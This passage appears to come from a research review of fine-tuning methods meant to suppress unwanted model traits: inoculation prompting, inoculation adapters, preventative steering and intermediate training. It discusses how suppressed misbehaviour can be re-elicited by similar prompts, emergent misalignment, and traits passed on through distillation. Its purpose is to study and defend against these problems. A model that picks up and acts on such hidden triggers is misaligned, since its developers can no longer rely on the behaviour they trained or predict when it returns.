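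They also tried replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained one adapter on only the unwanted trait, froze it, and kept it attached while they trained a second adapter on the task. Then they removed the first. This worked even when no prompt could elicit the trait, for example because the model had not yet learned the cipher it was supposed to avoid. A random adapter of the same size did not have this effect. On average, the adapters did better than the other methods, but the confidence intervals are wide, and the version that suppressed the unwanted trait most also lost more of the wanted one.

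### Triggers that remain after inoculation

An inoculated model can learn to tie its misbehaviour to the inoculation prompt. This is harmful mainly if other prompts also trigger the misbehaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts of a similar form could do so, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers and including written reasoning each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

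*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in two sizes of Qwen2.5, the prompts that brought back a suppressed behaviour most strongly were the ones the fine-tuned model represented most like the training context. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted this less well. The result resembles Li and colleagues' finding about how far emergent misalignment spreads, and it suggests that a trigger will be broad if the model doesn't distinguish it well from other prompts.

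Varying the training prompts may help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds prompts that should not elicit the behaviour, including negated versions of the inoculation prompt. Leaving out the negated prompts increased average leakage across six set-ups. These prompts seem to serve as counterexamples that keep the trigger from becoming too broad. If so, the developer again has to guess which ones to include. Riché and colleagues' adapters avoid much of the problem because the developer removes the trigger along with the adapter. The simplest version produced no new triggers in three tests.

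### Making the wanted feature easier to extract

The extractability hypothesis also suggests making the target feature easier to extract before fine-tuning begins. No one appears to have tested this directly, for example by running the intermediate-training experiment proposed earlier for BERT.

Three experiments added a training stage, but none used it to make a wanted feature easier to extract and then set that feature against a rival. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), cited by Cruz and colleagues, used transfer learning to make language models more responsive to hierarchical or recursive structure, which shows that earlier training can change a model's inductive bias. The "Bob" experiment changed what the model associated with a name, not how easily it could detect a feature of the input. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning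 to teach the model a new token meant to confine unwanted behaviour to prompts containing it. The behaviour also appeared without the token, and negating the prompt often still produced it.

Such training could fail even if the hypothesis is correct, because extra practice at finding the target feature might also make the spurious feature easier to extract, leaving the ratio unchanged. Researchers would have to measure both features again afterwards, since even methods designed to reduce reliance on a shortcut have made the shortcut easier to extract.

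### What a developer must know in advance

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples | The unwanted feature, and a way to write examples that isolate it |
| CAFT | The unwanted concept, and labels good enough to find its direction |
| GRASP | A complex task, a complete trial run, and a judgement about what the trial run reveals |
| Inoculation prompting | A precise description of the unwanted behaviour that the model can act on |
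| Preventative steering | The unwanted trait, and a vector for it |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples that show the unwanted trait alone |
| Intermediate training (untested) | The wanted feature, and examples labelled for it |

Precision matters most for inoculation prompting. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), one model learned from another's outputs and picked up its preference for a particular animal. Vague inoculation prompts did not prevent this, and how well a prompt worked depended strongly on how specifically it named the preference. A developer who does not know what form misalignment will take cannot write a prompt that specific.

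Intermediate training is the only method in the table that starts from the wanted feature. Developers usually know more about what they want than about everything that could go wrong, so it seems unfortunate that nobody has tested this method.

No one has shown that a probe run before fine-tuning can predict which feature a current model will use. The closest result is a rule for choosing inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that how strongly a prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour before training correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. The rule failed on Qwen 2 7B, a pretrained model without assistant training, because none of the prompts elicited the behaviour. It also ranks prompts only for a problem the developer already knows about, and does not predict which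 shortcut the model will learn. The hidden-state measurements came from models that researchers had already fine-tuned, and GRASP needs a full trial run. For now, the more dependable way to find out which feature a model will pick is to fine-tune it and test it on examples where the features disagree.
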